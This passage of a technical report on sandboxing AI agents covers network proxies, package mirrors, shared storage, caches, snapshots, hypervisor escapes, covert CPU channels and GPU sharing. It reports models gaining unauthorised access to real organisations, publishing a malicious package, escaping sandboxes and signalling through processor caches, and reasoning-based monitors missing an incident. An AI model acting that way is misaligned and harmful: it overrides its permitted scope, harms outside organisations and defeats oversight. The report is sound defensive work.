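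Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on a real virtualisation host, each covering one representative case, and all passed. In one, the microVM installed a Python package from a permitted registry. In others, the proxy refused a metadata address, held a request to an unlisted site until it failed for lack of approval, and blocked a credential's placeholder in the wrong header. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, and found nine faults, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to another site while the record named only the approved one.

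These are the developer's own tests of a first version, and none of them involved a capable agent trying to get out. Ghosh did not measure how much the checks slow ordinary work. In every reported run, the signer used the same user account as the main program on the host, so another process under that account could have forged records, although the agent could not.

The design removes direct connections between sandboxes, but it does not control what a permitted host does next. On most encrypted connections the proxy sees only the host, the port and the server name. Ghosh cites the public module mirror for the Go programming language, which fetches each module from the host specified in its name, so an agent could use it to send data to a site of its choosing. Ghosh says the only remedy is a smaller allowlist.

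Ghosh puts the controls on the host to keep them out of reach of hostile code in the virtual machine. By that argument, Anthropic's added proxy in Cowork is in a weaker position. However, Anthropic's proxy checks whose account a request uses, which would stop the upload to the attacker's account. Tracekit Box at its default settings would not read the contents of such a request unless the operator had attached a credential to the destination host.

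### Assumed and tested isolation

The counts in the table describe an intended configuration. An operator who concludes from it that a sandbox is sealed is only assuming isolation until someone has tried to get out and failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when the company relied on that assumption.

Anthropic was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A company called Irregular had built the test environments, which were connected to the internet. Anthropic believed they had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts. It attributes the fault to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew of the fault until July.

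In three incidents across six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs a model attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of that company's systems. The model's sandbox had no direct connection to any of the 15 machines. PyPI linked them to the sandbox because it accepts uploads and serves downloads, just as the writable mirror links A3 to A7.

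Anthropic discovered the open connection because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs and identified the three incidents within a day of starting. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The search was also limited to runs that Anthropic thought could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the search missed a set of runs that did have access. Staff found these runs while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the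 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic had also said that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it considered this too strong a conclusion to draw from the models' written reasoning. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output from its incident in isolation, classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified signs of a real system for about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A record of connections to public addresses does not depend on what the model writes about them.

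OpenAI has reported that one of its models exploited a real website from a misconfigured environment at the same partner. This adds little independent evidence about how common such mistakes are, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the companies' disclosures to the same underlying issue.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model being tested to look for ways out of the sandbox. The model would first analyse the configuration and then try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Trying to contact an outside server would have revealed the open connection in these incidents, but it would not reveal a route through a mirror. A tester therefore also has to try uploads, administrative requests and fetches on every service the sandbox can reach.

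### The objection that agents need packages and data

An agent that cannot obtain software or data is of little use, so one might object that some indirect route always remains and that closing the other routes only makes work harder. Irregular makes a related argument that controlled internet access is "at times critical" to a realistic security evaluation, because real attackers use the internet.

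Few useful installations can remove every route, but the remaining routes can differ greatly in how much information they carry. Suppose a read-only mirror fetches from one registry, offers 1,000 fixed packages and keeps each one after the first download. The registry receives at most 1,000 requests, and the sandboxes can influence only which packages the mirror fetches and in what order. If timing carries no information, the order of 1,000 items can encode about 8,500 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. All twenty sandboxes share that total, and only someone with access to the registry's records could read it. A mirror that fetches from any address can send that much in a few requests and then keep sending more. If the operator downloads all 1,000 packages in advance, the agents still have their software and the registry receives no information about their choices.

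Data can often arrive the same way, as a read-only copy made before the task starts. Results have to leave the zone, but they can go through a check first. Tracekit Box returns an agent's changes as a list of edits, and the signer has to approve every file before the program writes any edits to the user's project.

Some tasks need the live internet, so their sandboxes cannot be sealed. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Testing the isolation would not have prevented this. For such evaluations, Anthropic says it will work with its partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its declared scope.

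That kind of monitoring is difficult in security tests because the permitted actions also look like attacks. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that most existing tools also flag legitimate activity. Monitoring ordinary agent tasks is easier because attacks are not part of the assignment, and a sandbox that needs only a fixed set of packages does not need to contact anything else.

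## Shared storage, caches and snapshots

The route counts for the package mirror did not include the storage system, where all twenty sandboxes keep their task files and results. A file can pass from one sandbox to another through this system, much as an uploaded package can through the mirror, and it may stay there for months. To find out which sandbox wrote the file and which ones read it, an investigator needs records that identify individual sandboxes, but many storage systems identify only the server.

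### Zoning and masking

A storage area network is a separate, fast network that connects servers to shared disks. Each server has an adapter with a permanent identifier, its World Wide Name. The storage system divides its disks into volumes, which a server can use like local disks. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026) describes two controls on which servers can use a volume. Zoning, which the network's switches usually enforce, determines which ports can communicate. Masking makes a volume visible only to certain servers. The storage system keeps a list of the adapters allowed to use each volume and rejects or ignores requests from any other.

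When the payroll database had its own server, these controls were precise. The adapter's name identified one machine with one job, so a log entry with that name was enough to show which program had read the data.

A virtual machine usually has no adapter of its own. According to VMware, which makes hypervisors, virtual machines without their own World Wide Names reach storage under the names of the server's physical adapters. If the invented installation kept its files on volumes of this kind, the storage system's records would list two servers but none of the twenty sandboxes. IBM describes the same effect on its mainframes, where all the operating systems sharing a port have the same zone membership and rights to volumes. The hypervisor can still confine each sandbox to its own virtual disk, so sharing a name does not necessarily let A3 read A7's files. But the storage system no longer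 checks this separation, and an intruder who controls the hypervisor can use every volume assigned to the server.

N-Port ID Virtualization (NPIV) is a standard that lets one physical adapter register several names, so that each virtual machine can have its own storage identity. According to VMware, an administrator can then monitor and direct storage access for each virtual machine. In VMware's product, this works only for virtual machines with a direct mapping to a storage volume. On OpenShift, a container platform, the adapters, switches and storage system must all support NPIV, and someone must set up zones and volume permissions for the new names, according to Broadcom's *Configuring NPIV for Direct Fibre Channel Storage Access to OpenShift Worker VMs*. Even with this setup, the storage system cannot distinguish between containers running in the same virtual machine, because they share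 its name.

Giving a virtual machine its own identity does not guarantee that it has separate permissions. VMware describes a procedure for one older storage system that automatically adds a virtual machine's new name to the groups its server already belongs to. The log becomes more precise, but the virtual machine can access the same volumes as the server.

NPIV also conflicts with the common recommendation to use hard zoning, which ties access to a physical switch port. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer hard zoning because a machine cannot gain access by presenting a false name. But all the virtual names on one adapter share one switch port, so hard zoning gives them all the same access. The operator has to separate them by name, through masking or name-based zones.

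### Block volumes, file shares and object stores

Volumes, file shares and object stores are three common forms of storage. A file share offers files and folders over an ordinary network. An object store holds items of any size, each under its own identifier, and programs request them through a web-style interface. The three differ in which identity they check and how much their logs can show.

| Storage | Identity it checks | What a detailed log can show | How the twenty sandboxes can become indistinguishable |
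|---|---|---|---|
| Block volume | The adapter's physical or virtual name | Which adapter read or wrote which blocks, without file names | They use their servers' adapters, so the log shows two servers. |
| File share | The client's network address and, if the operator requires a login, a user account | Which account opened, changed or deleted which file | They log in with one account, or their servers connect to the share on their behalf. |
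| Object store | The account, role or key that comes with the request | Which account or role read or wrote which object | They all have the same key. |

A file share or an object store is more useful to an investigator than a volume if each sandbox has its own account or key and the operator has turned on the detailed log. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to log management and security events for all types of data, but to log data access in general only for "extremely sensitive data". The events they list for logging also include failed attempts to open sensitive files and access to critical ones. Agents' working files probably fit none of these categories, so an operator who follows the advice may have no record of who read them.

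### Shared writable folders

Sandboxes that can all read and write the same folder can use it to exchange anything a file can hold, including data, programs, passwords and messages. If all twenty sandboxes run at once, the folder creates the same 380 routes as a writable mirror. If an operator instead runs 1,000 sandboxes one after another with the same folder, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs in which the later sandbox can read what the earlier one left. Blocking connections between these sandboxes has no effect, because no two of them exist at the same time.

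A network monitor would record two permitted connections to the storage system, perhaps weeks apart, with nothing to link them. If the traffic is unencrypted, an analysis program may recover the file names. Otherwise the investigator needs the file server's log, which would show a write by A3 and a later read of the same file by A7. Such a pair is often innocent, because the folder is meant for sharing files.

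### Caches

A cache stores the results of earlier work for reuse. Programmers often cache compiled software. The build program computes a key from the source files and settings, and if the cache has an entry under that key, the program uses the stored result instead of compiling again. If A3 can write to the cache, it can store an altered program under the key that A7's build will later compute. A7 then receives A3's file without having chosen to open anything from A3.

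Some caches compute the key from the stored content, so A7 can recompute the key and detect a substitution. If the key is computed from the source files, A7 would have to compile the program to check the result, which the cache is meant to avoid. It is safer to let only a trusted build service write entries and to give sandboxes read-only access.

Caches also reduce what a network monitor can record. When a cache already has a web page or package, it makes no outside request, so the firewall logs only the first fetch, however many sandboxes use the result. The cache's own log can supply the missing information if it records who wrote each entry and who read it.

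### Machine images

The management plane creates sandboxes from machine images, which are templates containing an operating system, installed programs and settings. Every sandbox starts with the full contents of its image, whereas a file in a shared folder reaches another workload only if that workload opens it.

Suppose an engineer installs scientific software in A3 and then saves A3 as the new standard image. If an agent has already worked there, the image may also contain an altered library, a scheduled job or an access key in a settings file. All later sandboxes, including those on server B, inherit them. Engineers can avoid this by building images from a written recipe on a machine that no agent has used.

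The copying takes place between the image store and the hypervisors, so it doesn't appear in the sandboxes' own traffic or pass through the zone firewall. The management plane's log can show who created the image and which sandboxes started from it. An operator can check whether the contents changed by comparing the image's cryptographic hash, a short value computed from its contents, with the approved hash.

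NIST's *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (October 2020) describes a related attack on backups. An intruder infects stored copies of operating-system images or software packages, and when staff rebuild their systems from those copies to remove the infection, they reinstall part of it.

### Snapshots

A snapshot records the state of a disk or a whole virtual machine at one moment. Storage systems usually save space by recording only the differences from a base copy. A hypervisor can also save the machine's memory, so the machine can resume in the middle of a calculation.

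Memory often contains secrets that the disk does not. A program may keep a password only in memory, and it must decrypt a protected file before using it. A snapshot that includes memory writes these secrets to storage. Operators use such snapshots to start sandboxes quickly, by preparing one machine and restoring many copies. If the original held a valid access token, every copy holds it too.

Even a disk-only snapshot can contain data its owner thought was deleted. If A3 downloads a credentials file at noon and deletes it at one o'clock, a snapshot taken at half past twelve still contains it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise operators to remove obsolete snapshots, protect the rest against changes and unauthorised access and, in many cases, stop a server that is allowed to use a volume from accessing copies of it. Their snapshot controls do not mention memory, so operators have to decide separately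 whether to save it.

A network monitor may detect a large transfer when a snapshot moves between machines, but it cannot identify the secrets inside. The management plane's log can show who made or restored a virtual machine snapshot, and the storage system's log can show the same for a volume snapshot. Logs kept inside the virtual machine are less dependable because restoring an earlier disk snapshot also reverts them. Both versions of the NIST guide recommend sending storage logs to a central server, and the same precaution works for sandboxes.

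### After a sandbox is gone

In the earlier example, the management plane deleted A3 when the task ended. That removed the running machine and normally its virtual disk, but left the results on shared storage, any cache entries A3 had written, and any images and snapshots made from it. Any backup that ran during the task may also hold a copy of the results. An investigator who looks only at running workloads would find no trace of A3, although the files it left could still affect other sandboxes.

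Overwriting old data on a virtual disk works if the disk is stored on magnetic drives, but flash drives write the new data elsewhere, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out. They list destroying the key as an alternative for encrypted data. An operator could encrypt each sandbox's disk with its own key and destroy the key on deletion. This would also make snapshots of the disk unreadable if they use the same key, but it would not erase files that the sandbox wrote to a shared folder.

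Deleting a sandbox can also destroy evidence. An operator who suspects a problem may want to save a snapshot first and let only investigators access it, since it may contain secrets. NIST notes that stored earlier versions of files can help show when and how an attack happened, though reviewing them can take a very long time.

### What agents add

All these routes existed before AI agents. A conventional program usually reads a results file as data and looks for particular values in it, but an agent can read any text in the file and may treat a sentence as an instruction. A plain text file can therefore change what an agent does, even if it contains no program and is correctly formatted.

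Documented cases from earlier sections are partly relevant to shared storage. Claude Cowork obeyed instructions hidden in a user's file, and Anthropic's models searched a repository's history for test answers. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it had obtained from an outside machine rather than from shared storage. OpenAI's 2026 incident also involved files and caches.

The way storage and agents work suggests other possibilities, but these cases don't demonstrate them. An agent that runs out of time could leave a note in a shared folder about which approach the next run should try. The operator may want this, but the note could equally describe a way around a restriction. Another agent, with a different task and wider permissions, could treat the note as part of its own assignment. An agent could also find an access key in an image or a restored snapshot and use it because it helps with the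 task. None of this requires hostile intent or a plan shared between agents.

The Cowork case makes it credible that an agent would obey another agent's note, but in that case an outsider wrote the instructions to mislead the agent. It doesn't show how often an agent would follow a note that another agent left during ordinary work.

### NIST's controls and one harmful file

The 2020 version of NIST's storage guide, SP 800-209, stays in effect until NIST completes its revision. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft revision was open for comment from 22 July to 8 September 2026. Both versions cover access control, logging, backup and encryption in detail.

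A simple test case is a harmful file written by an authorised agent. Suppose the agent in A3 writes a text file to the shared results folder, as its task allows. The file includes an instruction for any readers to copy their own access keys into the same folder. The agent in A7, which also has permission to use the folder, later opens the file.

| Control in the guide | Effect on the file |
|---|---|
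| Zoning and masking | None, because both servers may use the storage |
| Login and unique accounts | Both requests succeed, but the log can identify A3 and A7. |
| Narrow, individually assigned permissions | A7 cannot open the file if A3 has a private folder. |
| Ban on running programs from read-only shares | None, because the file contains only text |
| Malware scan when someone opens a sensitive file | Probably none, because the sentence resembles ordinary writing |
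| Encryption of stored data | None, because the storage decrypts the file for authorised readers |
| Protection against changes | Preserves the evidence, and also the harmful file |
| Alerts for unusual file access | Useful only if A7 does not normally read A3's files |
| Review of what users place in shares | Can find the sentence if the reviewer understands what it asks for |

Most of these controls restrict who can reach the data, and both agents in the test are allowed to. The 2020 guide describes a similar danger, in which an intruder controls a storage client and can read and write whatever that client could. An agent that writes a harmful file has the same access as that client, although nobody has broken in. The draft omits the guide's section on this danger, along with other descriptions of attack routes, as generic.

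A storage system arguably shouldn't have to judge what a sentence means, and the guide doesn't claim to solve that problem. Its rule on narrow permissions can still help considerably if the operator applies it to each task instead of to agents as a group. Each sandbox can have a private folder for its results and read-only access to its inputs. A separate program, or a person for important work, then checks each result before copying it to a folder that other agents can read. Giving twenty agents private folders removes all 380 direct routes between them through storage, so every file that passes between them goes through the check. The check can miss a harmful sentence, and it delays agents that need to work together closely.

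Where agents have to share a writable folder, the operator can at least keep a complete access log, even if the data isn't sensitive. If 1,000 tasks a day each perform 10,000 file operations, a full log grows by 10 million entries a day. Recording only each task's first read and first write of each file would add 100,000 entries a day if the average task reads and writes 50 files. That would still be enough to list every later task that opened a file A3 had written.

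## Shared kernels, hypervisors and processors

Private folders and a read-only mirror restrict what the twenty sandboxes can exchange through storage and other services, but the ten sandboxes on server A still share one processor and one hypervisor. An agent that took control of that hypervisor could reach the other nine sandboxes without sending a packet or opening a shared file.

How many sandboxes a flaw exposes depends on where the flaw is. Each sandbox in the invented installation has its own kernel, so a flaw in A3's kernel exposes only A3. A flaw in server A's hypervisor exposes all ten sandboxes there, and control of the management plane exposes all twenty. If the operator used containers instead, a flaw in a server's kernel would also expose all ten sandboxes on that server.

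### Five ways to isolate a sandbox

A program can calculate by itself, but it has to send a request to a kernel to open a file or start a connection. Code in an ordinary container sends these requests straight to the host's kernel, a very large program in which researchers regularly find flaws. gVisor passes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. The other three options give each workload its own kernel and rely on the processor's virtualisation features to keep the workloads apart. One of them, Kata Containers, can run its virtual machines with another, Firecracker, a small program that Amazon Web Services developed for its Lambda service.

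| Technology | What sandboxes on one server share | What a single flaw can expose | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and the hardware | A kernel flaw can expose the host and every container on it. | Very little |
| gVisor | The same, but code reaches the kernel through far fewer requests | A flaw in gVisor exposes one sandbox's gVisor process. Reaching the host usually takes another flaw. | Each request to the kernel takes longer, while pure calculation loses little. |
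| Kata Containers | The hypervisor and the hardware | A hypervisor flaw can expose the host. A flaw in a guest's kernel exposes one workload. | Every workload has to start a kernel and keep it in memory. |
| Firecracker | The host kernel's virtualisation functions, a few emulated devices and the hardware | The same as for Kata, with less code in which a flaw could occur | A small delay at the start |
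| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, many emulated devices and the hardware | The same as for Kata, with more code in which a flaw could occur | The slowest start and the most memory |

Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* reports the Firecracker project's figures for its own software. A microVM starts in less than 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of memory beyond what the guest uses, and one host can create up to 150 a second. At that rate, a host would need about seven seconds to create 1,000 sandboxes, and starting a sandbox that lasts twenty seconds would take less than 1 per cent of its life. Speed is therefore a weak reason for running agents in ordinary containers, though the figures don't measure how fast an agent's code runs after the microVM starts.

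There is little evidence about how well each boundary resists an agent. Alex Zenla, the founder of Edera, described one benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to LinuxInsider. It tested nine language models in 18 container scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. In scenarios with common configuration mistakes, the leading models always escaped. The average covers both careless and careful configurations, so it doesn't mean that a well-configured container fails half the time. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at escaping. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so Zenla has a commercial interest in containers being seen as weak.

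Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that an agent tested in August 2026 escaped three times from a standard virtual machine but not from the Firecracker microVM, although the first attempt crashed the host before it finished. OpenAI's agents escaped from microVMs when the company asked them to try, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*, so the Firecracker result does not show that microVMs are escape-proof. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and The Stack quotes an OpenAI engineer arguing for microVMs over containers and gVisor.

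A separate kernel also does not stop harmful traffic on a permitted connection. In July 2026, Red Hat tested three identically configured copies of a coding agent on its OpenShift platform. One ran in Kata Containers. Another ran on a shared kernel under NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program that checks an agent's outgoing connections and file access. The third used both Kata Containers and OpenShell. Red Hat tried to send secrets to an outside address from each copy, and also attacked the kernel.

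| Attack | Kata Containers only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Attack on the kernel | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

Red Hat, which sells the Kata product, chose one attack to suit each defence. The test illustrates how the two defences handle different attacks, but it does not measure how often either would stop a determined agent.

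### Monitoring on a compromised host

OpenShell's programs share a kernel with the agent they supervise. Red Hat points out that an attack on the kernel could therefore corrupt the enforcement software as well as bypass it. An intruder who controls the host's kernel can also stop port mirroring, eBPF monitoring programs and kernel-based firewalls.

An intruder can stop the monitors, but a central server that expects a message from each one every minute can then raise an alarm. If the intruder leaves them running and removes selected events from their output, the tampering is harder to notice because the analyst still receives records that look normal. Virtual machine introspection, which observes a guest's memory from the hypervisor, likewise depends on the hypervisor being uncompromised.

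NIST's *Security Recommendations for Hypervisor Deployment on Servers* (Chandramouli, 2018) treats everything inside a virtual machine as untrusted and the part of the hypervisor that separates the machines as trusted. It lists escape from a virtual machine as a major threat, caused by design flaws in the hypervisor or by faulty or malicious device drivers.

Chandramouli recommends a measured start to justify trusting the hypervisor. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it and stores the result in a protected chip. Another computer can then request a signed copy of the results and compare them with approved values. This detects altered software, but it can't detect an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the approved version, because the flawed software matches its approved hash.

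Records that have already left the host are safer if the host has no permission to delete them. A DPU can also keep recording packets because it has its own processor. Neither source can show what happened in the host's memory after the intruder took over, so an investigator should treat anything the host recorded after that point as unreliable.

### The VMware flaws of March 2025

Such escapes have happened outside the laboratory. Broadcom's advisory *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes three flaws in the hypervisor products of its subsidiary VMware. When Broadcom published it on 4 March 2025, the company had information suggesting that attackers had already used all three. The most serious flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine run code on the host. Broadcom offered no workaround, so operators had to install the updates.

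On a conventional server, the need for administrator rights is a real obstacle for an attacker, because web programs normally run under restricted accounts. Operators often give sandboxed agents those rights so that the agents can install software. These agents therefore start with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain.

Many organisations rely on endpoint tools, which run inside a computer's operating system and report suspicious processes, logins and file changes. Such a tool inside the guest might have recorded how the attacker became an administrator and which program began the attack. It could not have recorded the code that then ran on the host, because a guest's operating system cannot observe the host's processes. In the guest's records, the intrusion would appear to end before its most serious stage.

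Broadcom did not state the number of victims in its advisory. The case shows that attackers have crossed this boundary in practice, but not how often, so operators cannot use it to estimate the risk.

### The management plane as a second way across

An intruder who can log in to the management plane can control virtual machines without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. In VMware installations, administrators use a server called vCenter, which can start, copy, change and delete every virtual machine. Intruders have installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives them hidden remote access, on vCenter servers and other equipment. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, NSA and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) attributes its use to actors sponsored by the Chinese state. At one organisation, the intruders reached vCenter with stolen credentials in April 2024 and still had access in September 2025.

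Broadcom says in *BRICKSTORM Backdoor to vSphere* that the attacks did not result from a vulnerability in vCenter or its hypervisor, though it also urges customers to install previously released fixes. The intruders mainly used stolen administrator credentials. The hypervisors kept the virtual machines apart as designed, but they also carried out the intruders' commands, which came from an authorised account.

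An endpoint tool can miss an intruder who copies the machine it runs on. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes what investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found in several of these intrusions. In at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to copy important servers, such as those that check logins for the whole organisation. They could then read files straight from the copies' disks. They never switched the copies on, so the security tools installed on them never ran.

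vCenter's own log did record the copying. In an example that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, an administrator's account started copying a login server at 03:37 and finished at 03:42. The deletion began at 04:05. An inventory taken the next morning would have looked normal, but anyone who read the log and knew that nobody had a reason to copy that server could have recognised the theft.

The intruders remained undetected for an average of 393 days, often longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators could not always find out how the intrusion had begun. In several cases the intruders had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

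Network monitoring or the inventory would have missed other parts of the campaign. Two of the 11 samples that CISA analysed could communicate between virtual machines over a virtual socket, which the hypervisor provides without using the virtual network, so mirroring the virtual switch's ports would not capture that communication. Intruders with this access could also create virtual machines that do not appear in the vCenter console, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint malware analysis report on Brickstorm backdoor*. A complete inventory therefore has to include what each server is actually running, which an operator can compare with the console's list.

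vCenter and the ESXi hypervisor do not support standard endpoint tools, as Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, explains. vCenter also sends no remote record of commands that someone types into its underlying operating system. It has a firewall, but administrators control that firewall through vCenter's own management interface, so an intruder with the right credentials can switch it off.

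Carrera's main recommendations include a hardware firewall to separate the management network from everything else. Administrators should reach that network only from computers reserved for that work, and ordinary administrator accounts should lose the right to copy and export virtual machines. Sensitive virtual machines should be encrypted with keys from a separate server, so that a stolen copy is useless without access to that server. For traffic between guests, Carrera recommends a distributed software firewall. Physical segmentation thus remains important for the management network, even where microsegmentation has replaced it between workloads.

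Mandiant has described a different group of intruders, UNC3944, that works through vSphere, the VMware product family that includes vCenter and ESXi. *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group had exploited a flaw in Dell's recovery software for virtual machines since at least mid-2024. Backup and recovery products need wide access, so an operator should count them as part of the management plane.

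These intruders were people, and none of the reports shows an AI agent doing the same. In the invented installation, the sandboxes have no permitted route to the management network, but the mirror and the storage system are connected to it so that administrators can maintain them. An agent that took over the mirror would therefore control a machine on that network. The operator can reduce the danger by allowing the mirror to receive administrators' connections there but not to start connections to the hypervisors.

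### An audit rule for shared servers

Payment card rules show how an organisation can adapt segmentation to this kind of sharing. The PCI Security Standards Council sets security requirements for businesses that handle card data. An audit covers the systems that hold the data and those connected to them, and businesses use segmentation to keep their other systems out of the audit.

The *PCI DSS Virtualization Guidelines* (2011) advise that a hypervisor is always in scope for PCI DSS if any virtual machine on it is. The other virtual machines on it are generally in scope too, unless the business can isolate them as thoroughly as separate physical machines on unconnected networks.

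If one sandbox on server B handled card data, server B's hypervisor would fall within the audit, and the business would have to justify leaving out the other nine sandboxes. Moving that sandbox to server A would bring server A's hypervisor into scope. An auditor who looked only at network diagrams would miss both hypervisors, because the sandbox could keep the same address and firewall rules throughout.

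Operators can apply the same principle to agents. The most sensitive sandbox on a server should determine how strictly the operator protects and monitors the hypervisor, even if the other sandboxes do nothing important.

### Side channels and covert channels

Sandboxes on one server can also affect one another without a security breach. They take turns on the same processor and share some of its fast memory, so one sandbox's activity can slightly change how quickly another's code runs.

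Workloads that share a kernel, hypervisor or processor are connected somewhat like two flats on the same water pipe. A side channel lets an observer learn something that another party did not mean to reveal, as when a resident notices the pressure drop every morning at seven and guesses that the neighbour is showering. A covert channel lets two cooperating parties communicate through a resource not meant to carry messages, as when the neighbour opens and closes a tap according to an agreed code.

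Whether a leak uses a side channel or a covert channel affects who can prevent it. A program can protect itself against some side channels, for example by using encryption code that takes the same time whatever the key is. A program that takes part in a covert channel has no reason to block it, so the operator has to close or limit the channel from outside. Keeping other customers off the server helps against spying by them, but it does not stop two agents that belong to the same operator from using a covert channel.

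In tests reported in October 2026, OpenAI's agents in separate microVMs communicated through shared hardware when the company asked them to. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that the agents had help in most tests and that most of the channels were slow.

How much a slow channel matters depends on what it has to carry. The times below assume a hypothetical rate of 10 bits per second with no errors.

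| Data | Size in bits | Time at 10 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 26 seconds |
| Note of 1,000 characters | 8,000 | 13 minutes |
| One megabyte | 8 million | 9 days |
| One gigabyte | 8 billion | 25 years |

This rate is too low for stealing a large database, but an agent could pass on a key or a short instruction while working on an ordinary task. Limiting a sandbox's lifetime also limits how much it can send. A sandbox that exists for twenty seconds could send 200 bits, which is less than one key.

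Some channels are much faster. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2017 conference paper that demonstrated a channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud that could carry a remote login session. At 100,000 bits a second, a gigabyte would take about 22 hours instead of 25 years. Operators therefore need to measure the rate on their own equipment before they dismiss the risk.

Network monitors and file server logs don't record data that moves this way. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI has updated its monitoring to detect communication through the processor. An operator without such a tool may still notice the consequences. For example, if A7 uses a key that only A3 received, the service that accepts the key can log the mismatch, provided it records which sandbox made the request.

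### Dedicated hosts and divided processors

Spreading the twenty sandboxes over four servers, five on each, would reduce the number of pairs that share a server from 90 to 40. Giving each sandbox its own server would reduce it to zero but leave much of the hardware idle.

A cheaper arrangement is to use dedicated hosts, which are servers that the operator reserves for one group of workloads. Cloud companies usually dedicate a host to one customer, which keeps other customers' code off it but puts all of that customer's agents together. To limit covert channels between agents, the operator has to separate those that must not communicate, such as agents that handle different clients' data. Agents that may already exchange messages can share a server because they gain little from a covert channel.

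Operators can also divide the resources within a server. Zenla recommends assigning each tenant to particular processor cores, which limits what tenants can learn from the parts inside a core. But on many processors, the cores still share a larger cache and the connection to main memory. Some processors can also divide that cache, and an operator can stop two sandboxes from using the same core at once. Each division leaves some capacity unused, because a busy sandbox cannot use what is reserved for another.

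Chandramouli recommends limits on processor time and memory because a faulty or malicious virtual machine could otherwise use so much that other virtual machines on the same server stop working. Such limits stop an agent from slowing down the whole server, but they can leave the small timing differences that a covert channel needs.

### Sharing a GPU

A graphics processor (GPU) performs many calculations at once, which suits language models and much scientific work. GPUs are expensive, so operators have a strong incentive to share them and can do so in several ways.

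| Arrangement | How it works | What workloads share |
|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | One virtual machine controls a whole GPU directly. | Nothing on the GPU at the same time, but the next user may find old data if nobody clears the memory. |
| Hardware partitions | The GPU divides its computing units and memory into fixed parts. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU allows up to seven on some models. | The physical chip and its connection to the server |
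| Virtual GPU | Software on the host gives each virtual machine a portion of the memory and usually lets the machines take turns on the computing units. | The computing units and the managing software |
| Time-slicing between containers | Containers take turns on the whole GPU. | The GPU's memory and computing units, the driver and the host's kernel |

Time-slicing a GPU between containers is the riskiest of these arrangements because of the driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU. Zenla notes that many GPU drivers are large, closed programs with the kernel's full privileges. When containers share a GPU, the driver runs in the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the whole server. With passthrough, the main driver runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw there exposes the guest.

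A GPU can read and write the server's memory without going through the processor, so a guest that controls one through passthrough might reach memory belonging to other guests. To prevent this, a hardware component called the IOMMU restricts each device to the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to it. Chandramouli warns that if the hypervisor does not use the IOMMU, one virtual machine could overwrite the memory of others.

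Zenla estimates that GPU security is a decade behind that of ordinary processors. Edera sells GPU isolation, so the estimate deserves some caution, but the monitoring gap she describes follows from how the hardware works. Tools on the host can record which program sent work to the GPU, but little of what the GPU then does. Some systems also let a GPU exchange data with other devices without involving the operating system, so firewalls and eBPF programs that run there do not apply to those transfers.

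Many agent sandboxes do not need a GPU, because the language model runs elsewhere. The operator can leave GPUs out of the sandboxes and run occasional GPU jobs through a separate queue, which gives each job a whole device and clears the device's memory afterwards. The queue logs which sandbox submitted each job, when the job ran and which device it used.

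## Where a monitor can sit and what it sees

A GPU queue records which sandbox submitted a job, but not what the agent's code did in the sandbox beforehand. To learn that, an operator needs a monitor that observes programs, files and connections while the code uses them. The monitor can run in the sandbox's own operating system, in the host's kernel, in the hypervisor or on a DPU, and its record of the same event differs depending on where it runs.

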